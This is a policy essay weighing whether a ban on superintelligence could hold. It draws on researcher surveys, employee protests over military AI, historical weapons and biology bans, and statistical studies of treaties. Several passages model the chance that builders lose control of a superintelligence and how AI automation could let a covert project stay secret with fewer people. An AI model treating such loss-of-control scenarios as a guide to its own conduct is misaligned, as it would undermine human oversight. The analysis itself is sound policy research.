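The closest evidence comes from surveys about military work, although the main ones did not cover superintelligence or breaking the law. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those they contacted. In September and October 2019, they asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on particular military uses of AI. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

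31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of those who opposed the weapons, 75% said they would avoid the work themselves, or roughly 55% of everyone asked. If AI researchers felt the same way about superintelligence, a recruiter could still approach about 4,500 of the 10,000 in the earlier example.

People in industry seemed more willing to do military work. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in the spring of 2020, asking how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the US Defense Department. About 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 4% of the people emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual in ways nobody can check.

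Aiken and colleagues also showed each person one of five invented contracts. Of those shown a contract to help American disaster relief by predicting extreme weather, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those shown a contract for headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. Each of those two groups had only about 20 people. For every contract, resigning was among the least popular responses to an employer's bid.

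The reasons people gave resemble those in the table. Asked for the most convincing reason to refuse, 59% mentioned causing harm, and the next most common answers were constraints on research, including limits on publishing. Interesting problems were the most popular attraction. A greater foreign threat would make 40% of those who already felt positive more willing, but only 9% of those who felt negative, so the people recruited through fear of an enemy may mostly be those who needed little persuading. Only 17% said they always knew who was funding their projects, and people who don't know they are doing secret work can't refuse it on principle.

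The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which ran that survey, later compared it with one that RAND conducted in 2021. RAND received 1,178 responses from software engineers, a response rate of 1.1%. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET points out that being comfortable with a use of AI is different from being willing to work on it.

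*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, comparing their stated concerns with the jobs they sought. Of six considerations in looking for a job, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, and only 55% of this group said they were now less likely to apply there. Others argued that somebody else would do the job anyway. A few thought military work would be an honour.

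Abdalla and colleagues' respondents also underestimated how many people in their field shared their objections. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 30% were concerned about the military using their work, but they guessed that only 17% of people in their field were. A ban could make it easier to refuse such work by correcting this sort of mistake, as supporters hope the FLI statement will.

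These surveys are a reasonable guide to which kinds of work people would resist most, since respondents consistently objected more to weapons than to logistics or disaster relief. They don't reliably show how many people would quit, because respondents can say they would resign without having to do it, and "resign or threaten to resign" includes people who are bluffing.

### Google employees and the Pentagon

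Many more Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, than resigned over it. In April 2018 more than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel its part in the programme, and around a dozen resigned, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*. But Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, so most of the objectors never had to decide whether to leave.

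The protest cost Google far more than the $9 million at which executives had valued the Maven contract when playing it down. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected Maven to bring in $250 million a year. The protest did not end Maven. Other large technology companies had also wanted the work (The Intercept, 2019), and Palantir, which specialises in government data, later became one of the main contractors. A ban that covered every company would have stopped the Pentagon from hiring another one.

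In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company went ahead while its researchers were protesting. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said they had less influence this time because layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and Google had shut down many internal mailing lists after Maven. Some employees didn't know about the deal because the company had never clearly announced it. In response, DeepMind's British staff began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to *UK-based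 Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). A union could make refusal more effective, because a company can replace a few objectors more easily than a whole department.

Many AI workers want shared limits. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a 2026 letter, “We Will Not Be Divided”, which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, was one of the AI company employees who endorsed the American superintelligence ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that superintelligence could go “extremely right or extremely wrong” and that people “shouldn't be playing such games”.

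These endorsements are better evidence that some staff would obey a ban than that they would quit if there were no ban, since anyone who quit alone might just be replaced.

### Los Alamos and Biopreparat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

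In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Robert Wilson, who ran a research division at Los Alamos, later said that leaving after Germany's surrender had not occurred to him. In July 1945, after helping to build the bomb, 70 people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Leo Szilard's petition urging President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the Japanese a chance to surrender on published terms.

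Secrecy also prevented Rotblat from setting an example. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Stigma spreads when people can see others refuse, so it may not spread easily inside a secret AI project.

No law forbade the Manhattan Project, so Biopreparat is a better test of what people do when a treaty forbids their work. Ken Alibek, who joined the Soviet programme in 1975, says in his memoir that a KGB officer told him a treaty banned biological weapons, and that the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Many people in less senior jobs knew only the cover story that they were working on vaccines or defences.

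The Biological Weapons Convention does not seem to have left the Soviet weapons programme seriously short of staff. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the convention took effect. Scientists in a closed country had few other employers, could not easily travel, and had good reason to fear the KGB. China could put similar pressure on its researchers. The United States would find this harder, but it could probably persuade many people that China was cheating, particularly if nobody could check.

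### When biologists held back

Scientists have sometimes kept to a ban that nobody could enforce. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resist antibiotics or spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards.

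The pause was unusually easy to keep because the field was small and its members depended on the same journals and public grants. Little money was at stake yet, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Anyone who broke it could not have published the results without admitting the offence. The scientists also expected to return to their work, whereas a ban on superintelligence might end some people's careers.

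Problems began when valuable discoveries were within reach. In 1977, San Francisco researchers competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the US government had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved type. The pause also had no effect on the Soviet weapons programme, which was then secretly beginning to use genetic engineering.

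In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines prohibited this, and scientists around the world condemned it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. He had forged an ethics approval, so some of the people who helped him may not have realised that the work was forbidden. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans, and some had objected, but none alerted the public.

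He Jiankui's case shows that a strong professional norm can achieve little if one small team is enough to break it. But he had expected fame, and he ended the secrecy himself. The punishment and outrage may have discouraged others, since no other scientist is known to have produced a gene-edited baby in the seven years after his announcement.

But the stigma seems to be weakening. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would research editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and its co-founder Lucas Harrington had trained with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the main gene-editing tool. Both companies say they want to establish first that the technique is safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, because American rules prevent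 regulators from considering a trial of embryo editing. Capable scientists and investors returned to the idea within a decade, which is a bad sign for a permanent ban that relies on disapproval.

### Who would still take the job

If conscientious researchers refuse, a secret project may end up with the people least worried about the danger. Despite warnings from other scientists, He Jiankui edited the twins' genes in ways whose effects nobody understood. People who refuse also give up their influence inside the project. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, just under half of respondents considered the chance to influence the Defense Department a good reason to work for it.

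Companies can also lose influence by refusing work. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms in 2026, while OpenAI and xAI accepted similar ones. The Pentagon then ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic may still have been right to refuse, but it lost its say in how the military used AI.

Such a selection effect makes a ban harmful only if it outweighs the drop in the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose that without a ban there is a 50% chance that somebody builds it and a 20% chance that the builders then lose control, so the overall risk is 10%. If a ban cuts the chance of building it to 10% but leaves a team three times as likely to lose control, the overall risk falls to 6%. If the ban cuts the chance of building it only to 40%, the overall risk rises to 24%. Losing careful researchers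 matters less if the project also loses so many skilled ones that it fails.

A researcher who doesn't believe superintelligence is dangerous has no reason of conscience to refuse to work on it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One, a professor from China, said people there thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors, was impossible or years away. The professor described Chinese companies as interested in applications and making money. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, Chinese researchers might feel little guilt about joining a superintelligence project and little enthusiasm for it.

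### If AI systems do the research

A secret project would need fewer willing scientists if AI could do their work. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic take that possibility seriously enough to have co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

The laboratories say that automation is advancing quickly. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People still supervised the research that Claude led,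 and a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's system completed successfully.

Automation could also make it less likely that someone informs on a banned project. Suppose a project would normally need 500 people, AI reduces that number in proportion to the share of the work it does, and each person independently has a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year.

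| Share of the work done by AI | People needed | Chance that somebody exposes the project within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 99% |
| 26% | 370 | 98% |
| 90% | 50 | 39% |
| 98% | 10 | 10% |

At the level Anthropic reported, losing human staff would hardly matter, even if leading research meant doing all of it. At 90%, the project would be much easier to keep secret, and the recruiter could choose 50 loyal people instead of settling for 500.

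The last few scientists on a secret project may be the hardest to replace with AI. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviewees distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The project might then need only a handful of scientists, but they would have to be very good. Such people are well known in their field, so colleagues and foreign intelligence agencies might notice if several of them disappeared from view.

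Automated research would also use more chips, and every chip running an artificial researcher is unavailable for training or experiments. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, but a covert project may be short of chips rather than money. Inspectors who could find large data centres would therefore still limit a project that no longer had trouble hiring.

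A government might already have a model that could do AI research when a ban began, or might steal one later. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, foreign governments may not know how few people a rival needs. A ban that stopped companies from improving these models would keep some human researchers necessary, but only if it took effect before the models could replace most of them.

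## Statistical comparisons of treaties and how to judge a ban

Political scientists have compared the behavior of many countries under many treaties, which should be a better guide than a few famous cases. One common finding, encouraging for supporters of an unverifiable ban, is that countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, even when nobody is likely to punish a breach. But a country that keeps a treaty might have behaved the same way without it.

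### Why compliance does not prove effect

Suppose 100 countries could build a certain weapon. Eighty have no interest in it. The other 20 want it, and half of them would build it without a treaty. Diplomats then agree on a ban that changes nobody's behaviour. All 80 uninterested countries join, along with eight of the 20 that want the weapon.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 88 | 12 |
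| Countries that want the weapon | 8 | 12 |
| Countries that build it | 4 | 6 |
| Share that build it | 5% | 50% |

More than 95% of members comply, and outsiders are 11 times as likely to build the weapon. Yet ten countries build it, the same number as would have without the treaty. A ban's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), so the effect here is zero. The gap between members and outsiders is entirely a selection effect, because most of the countries that joined were never going to build the weapon.

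Governments also choose which treaties to write. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) compare governments to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it makes countries act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By that standard, many Cold War arms agreements were shallow. An American–Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%.

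Deep treaties need more enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. Let T be what a country gets in each period when everyone complies, N what it gets without a treaty, and D what it gets in the period when it cheats. If the others respond by abandoning the treaty for k periods, complying pays when

D − T ≤ (T − N)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

where δ is the present value of receiving 1 in the next period. The left side is the gain from cheating and the right side is the cost of the punishment. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and δ is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment can't protect one that cuts them by more than about 37%.

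However, some deep treaties have worked. The START treaty of 1991 cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues discount it because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That objection is reasonable for START, but it applies less to the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, because few people expected the collapse then. The 1987 treaty also included on-site inspections.

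A ban on superintelligence would be extremely deep for the United States and China but shallow for most other countries, which couldn't build superintelligence anyway. If 190 countries joined and only those two cheated, the compliance rate would be 99%.

### Screening members or constraining them

A treaty screens if it mostly attracts countries that already meant to comply, and constrains if it changes what its members do. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tried to separate the two effects using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

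The data covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But many governments changed their policies before they signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years beforehand, from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

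An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also adjusted for factors that can't be measured directly, such as how much a government values open markets. She used a model that estimates the decision to sign and the later behaviour together. If countries that were more likely to sign than their measured differences predicted were also more likely to comply than predicted, she attributed the link to hidden motives and not to the treaty. The estimated effect fell to 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

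In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If a government removes its restrictions so that it can sign, it may be responding to the treaty, and von Stein would then have counted part of the treaty's effect as selection. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in her model. When they changed only the adjustment for hidden motives, the estimate fell from 16 points to 13, so most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other choices, especially how each model handled time. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got a result close to Simmons's original.

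Both sides were using the same data on economic policies that governments don't usually hide, and their estimates still differed by a factor of two. Estimates for a ban that people break in secret will be less certain. Before a superintelligence ban, developers might do the opposite of what the IMF's members did and hurry to finish their work before the ban took effect. A comparison that started on the day of signing would miss the harm from that rush.

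### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The difference does not show how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because Kennedy was describing a fear and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 earlier studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

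Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched data, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

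In the example with 100 countries, perfect matching would compare the eight members that want the weapon with the 12 outsiders that want it. Half of each group build it, so the comparison would correctly find no effect. But a researcher has to know which members want the weapon, and governments that want nuclear weapons have strong reasons to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge they could not measure these preferences perfectly. Their tests suggest that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

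Undiscovered programmes are another problem, since treaty members have more reason to hide them than outsiders do. If researchers knew about every programme outside the treaty, they would need to have missed about five-sixths of the weapons activity inside it to account for the whole gap. That seems unlikely, but missing fewer programmes could still make the treaty look more effective than it was.

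CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that data of this kind can settle the question. Even if the estimate is right, it combines the effect of the promise with the effects of what came with it, including inspections, help with civilian nuclear power and, as Coe and Vaynman have argued, joint American and Soviet pressure on allies.

### A review of 224 studies

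The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), is much less favourable to treaties. It covers 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pools the results of 82 of them. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on security, human rights, humanitarian problems, the environment and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

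Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling a country from a treaty's governing body. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties with arrangements for complaints, oversight or transparency were no more effective than those without them. This weakens the case that inspections would be enough to make an AI treaty work. It also fits the history of poison gas, where governments often knew about a breach and did little.

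Researchers found larger treaty effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may change behaviour through social pressure. Supporters of the FLI statement would welcome that explanation. But selection could produce the same pattern if governments tend to sign just after changing their policies, as they did with Article VIII.

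There are several reasons to be cautious about the pooled results:

- **No measurable effect is different from no effect.** Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many of these treaties either did not work or lacked rigorous studies.
- **The common scale mixes size with certainty.** To compare very different outcomes, the reviewers converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z-statistic of 2. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and double the Z-statistic, even though the treaty worked no better.
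- **Countries choose enforcement too.** They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.
- **Punishment may not appear in the treaty.** Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist, points out that violators of security treaties often face sanctions or even military attack when the treaty itself has no formal penalties. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had proposed counting informal methods such as "naming and shaming" as enforcement.
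- **Some treaties leave nobody to compare.** The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Nearly every country joined it within a decade, so researchers had few non-members to use as a comparison.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, particularly for a treaty between two superpowers, because the review excluded two-party agreements. It found tentative signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups work better, which favours starting with the United States and China.

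Trade treaties may do well partly because each country gets something valuable that the others can take away. A superintelligence treaty could imitate this by giving members access to chips or useful AI services and cutting off anyone who cheats. The threat would be weak against a country that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient.

### Lists of banned and abandoned technologies

Other researchers have looked for patterns across many technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, review attempts to control weapons from ancient times onward. They judge success by whether states held back, so they count a treaty that everyone ignores as a failure.

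Scharre and Lamberth explain the results partly by how desirable control was and partly by how feasible it was. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is. Control is more feasible when the rule is clear, countries can check on one another, and only a few countries have to agree. An unverifiable ban on superintelligence would do badly on military value and checking but fairly well on the number of countries.

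Many of their judgements could reasonably have gone the other way. The Geneva Protocol, for example, looks like a success in Europe during the Second World War and a failure in Ethiopia. The same people judged the outcomes and the causes, and a researcher who knows that armies gave up a weapon can easily decide that it had little military value. The list also lacks a comparison group of weapons that nobody tried to control, some of which armies abandoned anyway.

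AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, started with cases of restraint. It collected technologies that people seemed to have a strong incentive to develop but didn't pursue, or pursued much less than they could have. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who helped found the group, gave examples including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

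This list can't provide a success rate, because it includes only technologies that people held back from pursuing. The judgement that they had a strong incentive to pursue them is also subjective, and Grace wondered whether some of the weapons she listed were simply not very useful. Several of the technologies would also be hard to exploit in secret. For example, a drug company that developed a forbidden vaccine would still need regulators' approval to sell it. The examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is possible and profitable, but they don't show that a ban on superintelligence would hold.

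### Hidden breaches and quiet restraint

All these studies depend on what somebody recorded, so hidden breaches make a ban look better than it is. A researcher scoring the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would have known about the suspicions over Sverdlovsk but not about Biopreparat's dozens of sites. In 1990 Iraq would have appeared in a nuclear database as a treaty member in good standing, although it was secretly breaching the treaty.

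A ban looks less effective when the restraint it causes goes unrecorded. A minister who drops a plan for a weapon because of a treaty may leave no record of the decision, and a physicist who decides not to apply for a weapons job almost certainly won't. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* calls the deterrent effect of inspections "silent evidence" because nobody can observe a programme that never started.

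There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Breaches tend to come to light as archives open and governments fall, so older bans may look worse than recent ones even if states broke them equally often. Researchers also learn more about open countries. South Korea reported its own small nuclear experiments, while Russia still keeps its military biological archives closed.

### Five questions to ask about a ban

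Calling a ban a success or a failure leaves out too much. It is more useful to answer five separate questions, each time comparing the record with the best estimate of what would have happened without the ban:

- **Did total activity fall?** This includes secret work and work by people the ban didn't bind. The number of members that complied is not an answer.
- **Did the ban delay the activity?** A ban that fails in the end may have bought years.
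- **Who continued?** They may have been more reckless than the people who stopped, or less competent.
- **Did it prevent the worst outcome?** Whoever does the scoring should decide what the worst outcome is before looking at the record. Otherwise supporters and critics will each choose a convenient one.
- **Did it help later verification?** A ban may give inspectors a legal basis or create an organisation that can employ them.

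The answers should not be added up, because four good ones would matter little if the fifth was that the ban had failed to prevent a catastrophe.

| Ban | Did total activity fall? | Did it delay the activity? | Who continued? | Did it prevent the worst outcome? | Did it help later verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (1970 treaty) | Probably | Probably, though bad management may explain the slow projects | Non-members and a few members, including Iraq and North Korea | No nuclear war so far, but deterrence may deserve the credit | Yes, a great deal |
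| Chemical weapons (1925 Protocol) | Use in war probably fell, but production was legal | Unclear | Mainly countries whose victims could not reply in kind | Gas war: mostly avoided in Europe in 1939–45, but not in Iran in the 1980s | Yes, but inspections began only in 1997 |
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Unknown; the Soviet programme grew | Not in the Soviet Union, as far as anyone knows | The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa | No large germ war so far, for unclear reasons | Very little |
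| Alcohol (United States, 1920–33) | Probably, perhaps by a third in the later years | The biggest fall in drinking was temporary | Bootleggers, some of whom sold poisonous liquor | Deaths from drink: partly, since some causes of death fell and poisonings rose | No |
| Cocaine and heroin | Probably, because illegal prices are higher | Perhaps, where enforcement stopped a mass market from forming | Criminal organisations | No, millions of people became addicted | Very little |

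Other people could fill in several of these cells differently. The "probably" in the nuclear row relies partly on Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate. The alcohol row has the best evidence on total activity, but economists disagree about how much drinking fell.

The last column is mixed evidence for the plan to ban superintelligence now and add verification later. When governments strengthened nuclear inspectors' powers, they could build on existing inspections. CSIS adds that near-universal membership of the nuclear treaty helped the IAEA check disarmament in Iraq and Libya and, later, Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. But the nuclear treaty required inspections from the start, even if they were weak, and governments found it much harder to add inspections to the chemical and biological bans, which began without that requirement.

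A superintelligence ban would be easier to evaluate if governments recorded a baseline before it took effect. They could count large training runs, find out who owns the AI chips, and measure how quickly algorithms are improving. Chip purchases and electricity use would be better measures of activity than published papers, though they would miss small projects.

### When one breach is enough

A ban can look safer than it is when judged by its average effect on each country. Suppose ten countries could start a superintelligence project, and treat the two figures from Fuhrmann and Lupu as each country's chance of starting one in a given year. A ban that cut this chance by 83%, from 6.65% to 1.14%, would be a great success by the usual standards. But if the countries acted independently, the chance that at least one started a project within ten years would fall only from more than 99% to 68%.

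Most statistical comparisons also count every country equally, so persuading Luxembourg not to build a superintelligence would improve average compliance as much as persuading China. When a single project could cause the harm, the chance that the most capable and determined country cheats matters much more than the average.

On the other hand, a study that recorded only whether somebody eventually built the forbidden system would count a ten-year delay as a failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence built today, and that each year research lowers the remaining chance by a tenth. After ten years it would be 17%. A ban that everyone knew would collapse after a decade could therefore reduce the danger by almost two-thirds.

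That assumes that safety research continues during the ban and that the eventual builder is as careful as today's companies. If the ban also stopped much of the safety research, so that the chance of disaster fell by only 2% a year, it would be 41% after ten years. A secret project that was twice as likely to lose control would then have an 82% chance of disaster, much worse than if there had been no delay. With the faster research, the same project would have a 35% chance.
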